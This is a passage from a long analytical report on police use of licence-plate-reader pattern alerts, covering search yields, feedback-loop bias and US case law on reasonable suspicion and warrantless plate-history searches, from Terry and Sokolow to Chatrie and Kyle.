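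The evidence is better for searches that officers choose to make themselves. In 2013 Chicago police searched four times as many Black and Latino drivers as white drivers, but found guns or drugs on white drivers twice as often, according to a city task force report cited by Injustice Watch, a Chicago news organisation. The difference in the number of searches could partly reflect who lives and drives where police patrol, but the difference in results suggests that officers needed less reason to search a Black or Latino driver than a white one.

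That inference isn't certain. If the white drivers police searched were more likely to have drugs in plain view, average success rates would differ even if police applied the same standard to everyone. But a twofold difference is large, and it means that innocent Black and Latino drivers went through more than their share of the failed searches.

Software that looks only at places and times could avoid some of this, as its defenders hope, but much depends on where its rules came from. Operation Pipeline, a federal program that began in 1986, trained 27,000 officers in 48 states to use pretext stops to look for drugs. The training encouraged racist profiles of couriers, according to an account quoted in a draft from the California RIPA Board, a state body that studies racial profiling by police. An officer trained this way may bring some of those ideas to a list of suspicious routes, even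 if the list never mentions race.

### Learning only from the cars police search

Unequal searches can also affect later alerts. The ACLU of Colorado (2025) describes a feedback loop in which biased policing produces biased data, and software trained on that data sends police back to the same communities. It cites research in which predictive policing software trained on drug arrests concentrated patrols in minority neighbourhoods. Those programs chose places to patrol rather than cars to stop, but travel-pattern software that learns from past searches could have the same weakness.

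Suppose 1 driver in 100 carries drugs on each of two highways. The software initially sends more police to the northern highway, so they search 900 cars there and 100 on the southern one. They find drugs in nine cars on the northern highway and one on the southern. A program trained only on those ten cars would estimate that 90% of couriers use the northern highway and would send even more police there, even though both highways have the same number of couriers.

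Counting finds per search would fix the problem in this example, because the rate is 1% on both roads. But if police no longer made any searches on the southern highway, there would be no rate there to compare.

The officers who write fixed rules like the one in Westchester learn from searches, even though the rules themselves don't. They are likely to remember a car with a hidden compartment better than 20 cars with nothing in them, and the paperwork may encourage this. Babb told Schott that the other driver's remark would "add into a paragraph if I find something on this guy". If he found nothing, he presumably wouldn't write the paragraph, leaving no written example of a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. The sheriff's office also regularly posted on social media about successful searches.

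The best remedy would be to search some unflagged drivers at random, but police can't lawfully do that on an ordinary road. Officers at border crossings may inspect vehicles without suspicion, so Customs and Border Protection could inspect a random sample there and check how many of the cars with drugs its software would have flagged. The results might not apply to highways far from the border, but they would be much better evidence than one agent's recollection.

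### Whether a low yield is worth it

Police can accept the arithmetic and still defend the alerts. Techdirt notes that some agencies argue acting on imperfect signals is better than missing serious dangers. A stop that finds nothing also usually ends quickly. The California RIPA Board's draft cites data from Washington, D.C., showing that three out of four stops ended within 15 minutes. If the 25 innocent drivers for each courier lost 15 minutes each, they would lose a little over six hours in total.

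Success rates also don't measure how much police find. The Oklahoma search that turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine counts as one success, and so does a search that turns up a joint. Alerts that were right only once in 26 stops could take far more drugs off the road than searches that found a joint every fifth time. This is a good argument for measuring what police seize as well as how often, although the Oklahoma search didn't begin with an alert.

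Six hours is also a low estimate of the time lost. Schott's stop lasted more than an hour, and 25 stops like his would take more than a day of innocent people's time. Officers lose the same hours, which they could have spent on reported crimes.

The bigger omission is violence. The ACLU and Policing Project's *Safe Roads for All* (2026) says that police kill hundreds of people during roadway stops every year, that those killed are especially likely to be Black, and that police have hurt thousands more by using force. By the ACLU's count, police make more than 20 million traffic stops a year, so if the two reports mean roughly the same kind of stop, a few hundred deaths would be one or two for every 100,000 stops. The risk in any single stop is very small, but police should weigh this risk before adding thousands of stops of people who have done nothing.

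False alarms from misread plates have ended badly more often. The Institute for Justice (2026) found at least 27 wrongful stops caused by plate-reader errors since 2018, and in nearly two-thirds of them officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake. Those cases came from news stories and court records, which are more likely to include frightening stops. Officers also tend to treat stopping a supposedly stolen car as high-risk, so they would probably point guns less often at drivers stopped for an odd travel history.

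Repeated stops may do harm even when nobody draws a weapon. The California RIPA Board's draft cites a 2019 study in which men who reported many police stops over their lives had three times the odds of current post-traumatic stress symptoms. The study doesn't prove that the stops caused the symptoms, since men who are stopped often may also have lived through more violence. It is still relevant because pattern alerts could lead police to stop the same innocent drivers repeatedly. The average innocent driver might lose only a few seconds a year to false alarms, while the technician could lose an hour every time she visits her father.

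## Whether a pattern alert gives police reasonable suspicion

A pattern alert probably doesn't give police reasonable suspicion on its own if it shows only lawful travel that is common among innocent people. No published ruling seems to have decided this for a software-generated alert. Judges have had few chances to, because an officer who wants to stop a flagged car can usually find a traffic violation. The alert tends to matter a few minutes into the stop, when the officer wants to hold the driver until a drug dog arrives and the violation no longer justifies the delay.

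### What police need for a brief stop

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and pulling a car over is a seizure. The standard for brief investigative stops comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop and peering into its window, about a dozen times in all. A single look would have been ordinary, but the repetition made him suspect that they were planning a robbery, so he confronted them, patted them down and found two guns. The Supreme Court sided with the detective because he could point to specific facts and explain what he had inferred from them.

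The Court applied the same standard to cars in *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975). Two Border Patrol officers in southern California had stopped a car because its three occupants appeared to be of Mexican descent. The Court held that this was not enough for reasonable suspicion. It added that officers near the border could also consider the usual traffic on a road, recent illegal crossings nearby and how the driver behaved, so travel can count towards suspicion.

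In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman who had seen nothing wrong stopped a car just to check the driver's license and registration, and found marijuana. The Court held that police can't pick out cars for such checks without some reason to suspect a violation. Part of its reasoning was that so few drivers lack a license that police would have to stop a great many licensed drivers to find an unlicensed one.

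### Two drug-courier profiles

Long before plate readers, federal drug agents watched airports for passengers who fitted a courier profile, a list of traits they associated with smugglers. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), an agent in Atlanta noticed a man who had flown in early in the morning from Fort Lauderdale, a city that agents linked to cocaine. He had only a shoulder bag and seemed to be hiding that he was travelling with someone. The Supreme Court held that these facts did not give the agent reasonable suspicion, because most of them described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers".

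The Court reached the opposite result in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). Agents had found about a kilogram of cocaine in Andrew Sokolow's bag. He had paid $2,100 for two plane tickets from a roll of $20 bills, under a name that didn't match the listing for his phone number. He flew from Honolulu to Miami and stayed only 48 hours, although the round-trip flight took about 20 hours. He also looked nervous and checked no luggage. The Court accepted that each of these facts about his trip was consistent with innocent travel but held that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion, even though the same traits appeared in a profile the agents used.

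Sokolow's short stay resembles the quick turnarounds that police look for in plate readings, so a court could hardly call such a pattern irrelevant. But the agents also knew about the cash and the name, which were suspicious regardless of his route. An alert about the technician who drives to Boise every second Friday would contain only her route and timing.

### Weak signs, tips and databases

Judges have to weigh suspicious facts together, even if each has an innocent explanation. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a Border Patrol agent stopped a minivan and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana. The van was on a remote Arizona road that smugglers used to get around a checkpoint, at about the time agents changed shifts. The driver had slowed sharply and avoided looking at the agent, and two children in the back had their knees raised, as if their feet were on top of something. An appeals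 court dismissed most of these facts one by one, but the Supreme Court rejected that method and upheld the stop.

*United States v. Runyon* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, shows how many small facts can count toward reasonable suspicion. A magistrate judge listed eleven reasons for recommending that the court uphold a Border Patrol stop, including a minivan, a temporary license plate, a Saturday, a shift change and a closed checkpoint. The strongest reason was that the back of the van sagged over bumps although the agent could see only two people inside. Four more turned out to be hiding below the windows.

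The agent had no plate-reader record of that van, so the case isn't a ruling on travel data. But it suggests that some judges would accept an odd travel history as one factor among many, since driving on a Saturday is a weaker sign than most travel patterns. The agent added the day and the shift change to his report only after the defence challenged the stop, and he considered them important because of his own earlier arrests.

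To justify a stop, a tip has to be reliable as well as describe suspicious conduct. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), an anonymous 911 caller said that a pickup had just run her off the road, and gave its plate number. Officers followed the truck for about five minutes and saw no bad driving, but stopped it and found 30 pounds of marijuana. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by five votes to four, partly because the caller was describing something that she said had just happened to her, and because police could have traced a false 911 call.

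*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) is probably the most useful precedent for defending an alert. A deputy ran a pickup's plate, learned that the state had revoked its owner's license, and stopped the truck because he assumed the owner was driving. The deputy had seen no violation and knew nothing about the driver. The Court held, eight to one, that his assumption was reasonable. It would not have justified the stop if he could see that the driver was clearly someone else.

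### Stopping a car on the alert alone

Police can make a decent argument from these cases. Innocent facts can add up to reasonable suspicion, and the Court said in *Glover* that officers may rely on probabilities. Software can also combine more facts than an officer can notice at the roadside. It might find a car that made nine trips in a year along a route couriers use, never stayed more than three hours, and had the same second car following a minute behind on every trip. Few innocent drivers would match all of that. A vendor could also test the software and show a judge its track record, which nobody could do for the caller in *Navarette*.

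One weakness in the comparison with *Glover* is that the deputy there suspected a specific offence, because the owner would be breaking the law simply by driving. The technician has done nothing illegal, even if every reading of her car is correct. The Court also stressed that the deputy had not relied exclusively on probabilities, and many pattern alerts would give police little else to rely on.

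The officer must also be able to explain the suspicion. A judge learns nothing about the technician from hearing that the computer flagged her. If the software gives only a score, the officer can't say which trips raised it or why they should have. If it lists the trips, the officer can describe them, but the judge must then decide whether four weekends in Boise are suspicious. Those weekends look much more like the facts in *Reid* than those in *Sokolow*.

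The same nine trips are weaker evidence if they turn up in a search of everyone's travel than if an officer finds them by looking up one car because of a tip.

Defence lawyers can challenge the plate readings as well as the inference police draw from them. NACDL's guide suggests asking for the type and model of the cameras, because the accuracy of a scan may affect whether police had reasonable suspicion.

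The argument against the alert seems clearly stronger for ordinary long-distance travel. A narrower alert might still give police reasonable suspicion. If software reported the only car that passed within five minutes of three burglaries in three different towns, the alert would tie that car to known crimes, and a court would probably let police stop it.

### Whether courts put a number on reasonable suspicion

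The Supreme Court has never set a minimum percentage for reasonable suspicion. It wrote in *Glover* that the standard "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy, so police don't have to show that a driver is more likely guilty than not.

The Supreme Court has avoided percentages even for probable cause, a stricter standard than reasonable suspicion. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men and arrested all three when none would say whose it was. If only one of them was guilty, each arrest had roughly a one-in-three chance of being right. The Court upheld Pringle's arrest, reasoning that the men were probably involved together, and declined to express the standard as a number.

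This approach works reasonably well for an officer's judgment, because nobody can calculate how often men who walk past a shop a dozen times are planning to rob it. Software alerts are different because their accuracy could be measured. In a separate opinion in *Glover*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an officer's "hit rate", if low enough, could defeat a claim of reasonable suspicion. A defence lawyer could make the same argument about software if police had kept records of the stops it led to.

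An alert with a precision of 3.8%, like the illustrative one, is right about once in 26 times and would be very hard to defend. If police could prove that an alert was right half the time, most judges would probably accept it. For alerts between those figures, judges would have to decide a question that the Supreme Court has so far left open.

### Hot-list matches

Courts have accepted hot-list matches much more readily, because police already have a reason to look for a listed car. In January 2024 an officer in Gautier, Mississippi, got an alert on his phone that a camera had recorded a car linked to Elijah Porter, who was wanted for aggravated assault. The officer checked the plate, found the car and pulled it over, although he had no description of Porter. He then found a pistol converted to fire automatically.

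In *United States v. Porter* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the plate-reader match was enough by itself to justify the stop. The officer knew the car's make, model, plate number and rough location, and what crime the warrant was for. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Traft v. Commonwealth*, according to Justia's summary, in a case about a driver wanted for missing a court date.

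Neither ruling covers an alert based only on travel. Porter's warrant came from an assault case unrelated to where he drove. If police put a plate on a hot list because of a pattern search, as they did with Zayas's in Westchester, a later match shows only that they have found the car again. Unless officers have learned something else in the meantime, their only basis for stopping it is the original pattern.

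### Why police seldom have to rely on the alert

Officers can usually avoid this question by waiting for a traffic violation. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in Washington, D.C., grew suspicious of a truck that sat at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds in an area known for drugs. The truck then turned without signalling and sped away. The officers caught up with it and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the stop was lawful because the officers had seen a traffic violation, whatever their real motive. A driver who thinks police chose him because of his race can bring a claim under a different part of the Constitution, but such claims are hard to prove.

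The traffic violation used to justify a stop can be minor. Arizona's Supreme Court has held that driving in the middle lane of an interstate could justify a stop, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *Justices side with Arizona police in ‘stay right’ case*. The officer who stopped Grace Knowles gave a similar reason, saying she had been in the left lane too long.

*Whren* doesn't help the police if the driver committed no violation. A Kansas trooper drove so close behind Mark Erich's RV that Erich crossed the line at the edge of the road to get some distance, and the trooper stopped him for crossing it. The trooper later said he had also seen signs of a secret compartment. A federal judge accepted that those signs might have been suspicious but ruled the whole detention unlawful because Erich had broken no traffic law, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Shaw v. Smith* (2026). The verdict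 for Alek Schott also depended on the jury's finding that he had not committed the lane violation.

In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld a traffic stop based on an officer's reasonable misreading of the law. The officer had stopped a car because one of its brake lights was out, although state law probably required only one working light. This leeway for mistakes doesn't extend to violations that an officer invents. The government could still argue that the alert justified such a stop, but it would have to reveal the alert to do so.

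States can set a stricter rule than *Whren*. In *State v. Ladson* (1999), Washington's Supreme Court held that the state constitution bars pretext stops. The court has since allowed stops with mixed motives if the violation was a genuine and independent reason for the stop. The state's plate-reader law would let an officer who had waited beside the highway for the technician's car rely on the lane violation, but the state constitution might not, because he would have trouble showing that the violation was an independent reason.

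Even in Washington, a driver would need to find out what prompted the stop. According to Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI Powered Surveillance* (2026), Joshua Windham, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, reviewed plate-reader records for one family's car. He said the records were consistent with either an officer looking up the car or a hot-list alert, and that it was hard to tell more from them alone.

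### Keeping the driver waiting

Police can hold a driver for a traffic violation only as long as they need to deal with it. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), a Nebraska officer gave Dennys Rodriguez a warning for driving on the shoulder and returned his papers, then made him wait seven or eight minutes before a dog walked around the car. The dog led police to methamphetamine. The Supreme Court held that police can't prolong a stop even briefly to look for another crime unless they have reasonable suspicion of one. They can also prolong a stop if the driver agrees to stay.

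Police may investigate other suspicions during time they would have spent waiting anyway. In May 2023 Sergeant Maurice James stopped Dewayne Ramdial in Oklahoma for signalling a lane change too late. Ramdial said he had been at a tattoo convention in Albuquerque. While a dispatcher spent about four minutes checking his license, James looked up the car's plate history. A camera had recorded the car that day in Gallup, well west of Albuquerque, and it had made the same trip at about the same time the previous month. James also searched online for the convention and didn't find it.

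In *United States v. Ramdial* (2025), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma, Kansas and four other states, upheld the search that followed, which turned up two kilograms of cocaine. It held that the look-up had not lengthened the stop. In *United States v. Frazier* (2022), the same court had ruled against a trooper who paused his work on a ticket to run a similar look-up. The court did not decide whether Ramdial's travel was suspicious enough, because both sides agreed that the outcome did not depend on when the sergeant's suspicion became reasonable.

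Software that produces an alert in advance avoids the timing problem in *Frazier*. The officer has the travel history before the stop begins, so reading it does not delay the driver. But the officer still needs reasonable suspicion to hold the driver after giving the traffic warning.

Recent rulings suggest that vague or mismatched travel plans often don't give police reasonable suspicion. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Robbins* (2026), a trooper stopped a rental car for going four miles an hour over the limit. The driver said they had visited a cousin in Yukon, Oklahoma, but his passenger, Teon Robbins, said they had been to California, Arizona and New Mexico. A dog alerted, police found 100 pounds of methamphetamine, and Robbins received a sentence of more than 24 years.

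The court reversed the ruling that had let prosecutors use the drugs as evidence. The trooper had asked the driver, "You just go to Yukon?", which could have meant either the whole trip or the latest stop. Since both men might have been telling the truth, the mismatch was not enough by itself. The decision isn't binding precedent, but its reasoning matters for plate readings, which can easily produce similar mismatches. If an officer has a map of the stops on a long trip, a driver who names only one may seem to be hiding the others.

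In May 2026 a federal judge in western Oklahoma excluded from evidence nearly 49 pounds of fentanyl found in a car driven by a man named Salazar. The deputy had relied on Salazar's nervousness, his odd travel plans and his not owning the car. The judge found that together these gave very little basis for suspicion, and noted that courts see the hunches that prove correct but not the drivers whom police search and release.

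### Travel records as grounds for suspicion

The nearest thing to a decision on pattern alerts is the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Sidor* (2024). On the last day of 2020, an officer on Interstate 40 became suspicious of John Sidor because he looked straight ahead, kept his hands at ten and two on the wheel, and didn't wave. The officer then saw him following a truck too closely. Before pulling him over, the officer looked up the car in a Drug Enforcement Administration database and got four readings:

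| Date | Camera | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Seligman, Arizona | West |
| 31 October | Kingman, Arizona | East |
| 30 November | Kingman, Arizona | East |
| 29 December | Kansas | West |

Sidor said he had borrowed the car to fetch a bulldog puppy from Los Angeles. The officer gave him a warning, then held him for about 45 minutes until a police dog arrived. Police found 32.5 pounds of cocaine and a pound of methamphetamine.

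All three judges agreed that Sidor's posture and alleged nervousness didn't justify the wait. Two held that the readings did, when combined with his borrowing the car and not knowing its owner. They called three end-of-month trips a "highly distinctive pattern". Judge Michael Brown dissented because the earlier readings placed the car in northern Arizona rather than California and didn't show who was driving. When asked what the trips meant, the officer had said only that they indicated some kind of criminal activity.

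The dissent is more convincing on this evidence. The officer testified that the car had made two earlier one-day turnarounds, but the plate readings show a quick return only in October. The single November reading can't show how long the car stayed anywhere. A camera in Los Angeles could have resolved much of the uncertainty about these trips.

The majority's reasoning could count against the technician, since her trips are even more regular than the ones in *Sidor*. She does drive her own car, though, and can explain why she goes to Boise. The Arizona Court of Appeals mentioned an earlier case in which a driver on the same highway had made several trips between California and Texas because he was moving house, which the judges treated as common and mundane. But the technician would be explaining her trips at the roadside, to an officer who may not believe her.

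The judges also accepted the dog's alert. Turbo had passed a certification that required an 80% success rate, and his training logs since then recorded no mistakes. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court preferred such controlled tests to a dog's record in the field, where officers may find nothing after a correct alert because the drugs are well hidden or already gone. By the same reasoning, a court might accept a controlled test as evidence that a pattern alert is reliable.

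A county judge in New York was much less willing to treat short trips as suspicious in *The People of the State of New York v. Paul Thomas*. The investigator found it suspicious that Thomas's car went back and forth between New York City and two places in Vermont, all of which he called known sources of drugs. The judge wasn't convinced that these places were drug hubs, and held that travelling between them couldn't add to the suspicion in any case. A trooper had also questioned Thomas closely so that police could compare his answers with the plate readings. The judge found that this questioning had unlawfully prolonged the stop, and suppressed the cocaine as evidence.

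In the Arizona and New York cases, an officer looked up one car and interpreted its trips. It is unclear whether judges would be more or less willing to accept a software alert. They might trust a program with a good test record more than one officer's opinion, or they might object that it had searched everyone's travel to find the driver. The Zayas prosecution doesn't appear to have produced a ruling on the question.

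### The Kansas Highway Patrol

Courts have examined travel as a reason for suspicion most thoroughly in a Kansas dispute that did not involve pattern software. After Colorado legalised recreational marijuana in 2014, Kansas state troopers treated drivers as more suspicious if they were travelling to or from Colorado. In *Vasquez v. Lewis* (2016), the Tenth Circuit ruled that a driver's home state was "so broad as to be indicative of almost nothing", and that using Interstate 70, the main road between Colorado and the east, was not suspicious. Troopers later testified that they still counted a driver's home state towards suspicion, and one said the patrol had trained him to.

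Jonathan Mummolo, a political scientist at Princeton University, analysed the patrol's stops for the drivers who sued. Out-of-state drivers made up about 35% of traffic but 77% of stops and 90% of dog sniffs, so troopers were about six times as likely to stop an out-of-state driver as a Kansan, and nearly three times as likely to use a dog after the stop. Mummolo estimated that the disparity amounted to 50,000 extra stops in under two years. He found no clear evidence that troopers discovered drugs or other contraband at different rates in the two groups.

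The drivers in *Shaw v. Jones* (2023) won at trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. The judge noted that troopers had recovered contraband in only 0.16% to 0.28% of stops each year from 2016 to 2021. Those percentages include every kind of traffic stop, so they aren't the success rate of drug searches, but they give some idea of how few drivers on a supposed drug corridor are found with contraband.

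The judge also ruled against a tactic called the Kansas Two-Step. A trooper ends the stop, takes a few steps away, then turns back and asks whether the driver would mind a few more questions. If the driver freely agrees, the conversation is legal and the trooper can use it to look for grounds for a search. The judge found that troopers turned back so quickly that a reasonable driver wouldn't have felt free to leave.

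The drivers have since lost most of the court order they won. The order barred troopers from giving any weight to travel to or from "drug source" states, and required them to record their reasons for suspicion and get written consent for searches. The appeals court suspended it on 15 February 2024, according to Justia's docket for *Erich, et al v. Smith*. In January 2026 a divided panel agreed that the drivers could sue, but said they had not shown a need for anything beyond mandatory training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Highway Patrol Gets Partial Reversal in Traffic Stop Case* (2026).

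According to Colorado Lawyer's *Shaw v. Smith*, the panel also set aside the part of the order about the Two-Step because the court had repeatedly upheld the tactic in individual cases. The panel sent the case back to the trial court, and it is unclear whether the judge has since issued a narrower order.

*Vasquez* remains the law in the Tenth Circuit's six states. An alert there that flagged out-of-state cars for using I-70 would give police almost no basis for reasonable suspicion. An alert based on repeated overnight round trips would be more specific, but neither *Vasquez* nor the Kansas litigation settles whether it would be enough.

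### Acting on another agency's tip

An officer doesn't always need to know the reason for a stop. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police in Ohio sent out a flyer saying they wanted Thomas Hensley for questioning about an armed robbery, and officers in Kentucky stopped him because of it. The Supreme Court held that they could rely on the flyer without knowing the evidence behind it, but only if the police who issued it had reasonable suspicion. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge or fellow officer rule.

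A local deputy can therefore stop a car on a Border Patrol tip only if the information the Border Patrol had would justify the stop. If its agents knew only that the car had made a short trip to the border, and that wasn't enough for them to stop it, it isn't enough for a deputy who gets the tip through a chat group. Passing the tip along can hide this problem, because a deputy who hears that federal agents are "tracking" a truck may reasonably assume that they have a good reason.

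In the Thomas case, the rule both hurt and helped police. An analyst in Vermont had told the New York investigator that Thomas was involved in drug trafficking, but the investigator couldn't remember the details. The judge gave the tip no weight because nobody told the court what it was based on. The investigator also radioed a trooper that he had seen Thomas speeding and changing lanes without signalling. The trooper hadn't seen this himself, but the judge let him rely on the investigator's account, so the stop was lawful until police prolonged it.

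Secrecy makes the rule harder for prosecutors to use. If they want a tip to justify keeping a driver at the roadside, they have to show the court what the agency knew. In a whisper stop, they would rather not mention the tip, so they have to defend the delay with what the officer noticed after pulling the car over, such as nervousness or a muddled account of the trip. The judges in the Robbins, Salazar and Thomas cases all found that sort of evidence too weak.

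## Whether looking up a car's past movements needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment limits searches as well as seizures, so a judge who approves a traffic stop may still have to decide whether looking up the car's past movements beforehand was a search, which would generally require a warrant. If the lookup was an unlawful search, the judge can exclude drugs found in the car even though the officer had a sound reason to stop it.

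Nearly every judge who has considered whether police need a warrant to look up a car's past movements has ruled that they don't. Judge Sara Hill, of the federal court in northern Oklahoma, ruled that they do in *United States v. Kyle* on 1 October 2026. She relied heavily on a ruling about phone location records that the Supreme Court had issued just over three months earlier.

### What a court can exclude

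If a look-up was an unlawful search, a court can suppress both the plate readings and any evidence police found by acting on them. For example, if a deputy illegally looks up a car's history, concludes from it that the driver is a drug courier, and searches the trunk for that reason, the court can exclude the drugs found there as well as the list of sightings.

A court would exclude evidence because of an illegal lookup only if there was a real link between the two. The deputies in Wisconsin who looked up a driver's trips to Michigan said they searched his car because they smelled marijuana. If a court believed them, it would probably still allow the marijuana as evidence, even if looking up the trips had been illegal.

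Prosecutors can also rely on exceptions. In the Mississippi case about Elijah Porter's pistol, the trial judge said that officers would have found the gun anyway when they listed the contents of his car after the arrest. Another exception covers officers who acted in good faith, such as under a warrant that later turned out to be defective. An officer who looks up a plate has no warrant to rely on, but in *Davis v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence that police had gathered under appeals-court rulings then in force, although the law had since changed. That ruling would help an officer in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, where the federal appeals court has said that police need no warrant for plate-reader data.

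### From a beeper to two hours of phone records

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and used its signal to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have watched the car go by. The defendant warned that the same logic would allow police to watch every citizen all day. The Court answered that it could apply different principles if police ever acquired such powers.

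In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a car. They lost because they had physically trespassed on the vehicle, but five justices also agreed, in separate opinions, that prolonged tracking invaded the driver's privacy even though he had been on public roads. They reasoned that following a car for weeks had once taken so many officers that police rarely did it, so drivers could fairly assume that nobody was recording all their journeys.

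In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied this reasoning to phones. Detectives investigating Radio Shack robberies had obtained records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of those records was a search. It stressed that phone companies kept such records for everybody, so police could reconstruct the past movements of someone nobody had suspected at the time. It did not decide whether police could get records for a shorter period without a warrant.

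On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court closed that gap for phones in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and police had no suspect. They got a warrant ordering Google to provide location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data for 19 users, then a longer record for nine of them, and finally the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie.

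The Court held that police conduct a search when they acquire a person's phone location records from Google, even if the records cover only two hours and a company holds them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid or whether prosecutors could use the records anyway because the officers had acted in good faith. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states.

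Drivers and police can both find support in Kagan's opinion. Drivers can point to its refusal to exempt searches that cover only a few hours. Kagan reasoned that a short extract is no less intrusive when officers can choose it, with hindsight, from a comprehensive database. A plate-reader database works in much the same way, although it holds far less about each person.

One reason she gave for not applying *Knotts* was that the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, which she called crucial to that decision, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Police can argue that a plate reader on a pole is more like the beeper, because it can't see inside a house.

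Gorsuch's vote is also less certain in a plate-reader case. He would ask whether police had searched a person's own "papers or effects", and that describes a company's photographs of passing cars less well than a phone user's record of his own travels. Drivers would still win without his vote if the other five justices voted together again.

### Melisa Kyle's Mazda

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, was parked beside an Oklahoma highway when Melisa Kyle drove past in a Mazda SUV with a California plate. He followed her and ran the plate through Flock's database. The results showed the car travelling from Oklahoma to somewhere near the border of California and Arizona, then heading back east. Highway officers often associate that kind of journey with couriers.

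Accounts differ over what drew Alaniz's attention. Smalley wrote that Alaniz saw Kyle change lanes without signalling and then searched Flock because of her plate. But Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting, quotes Judge Hill as writing that he followed the Mazda "for no apparent reason" except its California plate. She also found that the plate was all he knew about the vehicle when he ran the queries, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). The lane change therefore came later and gave him grounds for the stop.

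Reason adds that a plate reader on the deputy's own car picked up Kyle's plate. The deputy could have learned of the plate from that device while parked by the road, so the two accounts are compatible.

When Flock's system prompted Alaniz for a reason, he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation". Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) points out that he had neither seen a violation nor gathered any evidence of a crime at that point. An auditor reading the log would probably have noticed nothing wrong. A California plate is also very weak grounds for suspicion in Oklahoma, because the Tenth Circuit said in *Vasquez* that a driver's home state means almost nothing.

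After pulling Kyle over, Alaniz kept looking through her plate history while questioning her about her travel. He based his questions on the sightings, about 50 in several states over a month. He then searched the car and found the 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

Hill ruled that the warrantless queries were an unconstitutional search, and excluded both the Flock records and everything from the search of the car. The evidence from the car was excluded because, as Smalley describes the ruling, the deputy had searched it mainly because of the Flock records. Without them he had a California plate and a lane change, neither of which would justify searching the car.

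Hill accepted that one sighting on a public road is harmless. A friend may mention seeing you drive past a shop last week, she wrote, but nobody expects a stranger to produce a 30-day log of their car's movements, with photographs, and offer it to police across the country. She also acknowledged that plate readers reveal less than phones do. She found them unconstitutional in this case because police could collect everyone's whereabouts over a long period and use them for any purpose later.

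This account persuasively explains what bothers people about the cameras, but if looking up one sighting isn't a search and looking up 50 is, courts would have to decide where between them a search begins. An officer also can't know how many sightings a query will return before running it. Kagan rejected a time limit for phone records partly to avoid such problems. A court could avoid them here by treating every query of stored plate history as a search, however few sightings it returns. That rule would be simple, but it goes further than Hill's emphasis on extended tracking.

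### Fixed cameras and gaps in the record

The leading decision for the police is *Porter*, in which the Fifth Circuit held in March 2026 that using the plate readers in Gautier, Mississippi, was not a search. The town had no more than about ten cameras, each recording a car only as it passed, and none could follow a driver indoors. The judges compared the system to the beeper in *Knotts* and added that nobody has a privacy interest in a plate number. They accepted that stored readings let police look up past movements, which had troubled the Supreme Court in *Carpenter*, but thought that these readings contained too little to matter.

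The court also relied on the officer's earlier failures to find Porter's car. Cameras had recorded it several times that day and the day before, but heavy traffic had kept the officer from finding it. The judges took this as a sign of the technology's limits. The failures show that a plate reader is poor at guiding an officer to a moving car, but they are much weaker evidence about searches of old readings, because traffic doesn't make stored records harder to read.

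Porter was also a wanted man whose car matched a hot list, so his case is a weaker guide to what police may do with months of travel records for a driver nobody is looking for. A judge could accept *Porter* and still agree with Hill about Kyle.

*Chatrie* came out three months after *Porter* but doesn't clearly undermine it. The Fifth Circuit thought plate readers were different from phones even though it had already decided in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that police conduct a search when they collect phone locations around a crime scene, a position the Supreme Court later adopted.

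In June 2025, Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called whether such searches need a warrant "a close and difficult constitutional question". In the case, *United States v. Sturdivant*, police investigating a series of robberies had searched plate databases without a warrant and obtained at least 26 photographs of Lawrence Sturdivant's car over six weeks. Calabrese let prosecutors use the evidence, but warned that the day when such searches need a warrant "might well be on the horizon".

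Calabrese compared the evidence with earlier cases, many of which involved only one or two sightings. The table shows the fuller records he listed alongside Kyle's and the two kinds of phone data the Supreme Court has considered. The daily rates for cars are simple averages.

| Record | Sightings | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google location records, as in *Chatrie* | One every two minutes or so | Continuous | 720 |
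| Cell-tower records in *Carpenter* | Not comparable in total | At least seven days | 101 |
| Kyle's car | About 50 | One month | 1.7 |
| *United States v. Bowers* | 106 | 4.5 months | 0.8 |
| Sturdivant's car | At least 26 | Six weeks | 0.6 |
| *United States v. Brown* | About 24 | Ten weeks | 0.3 |

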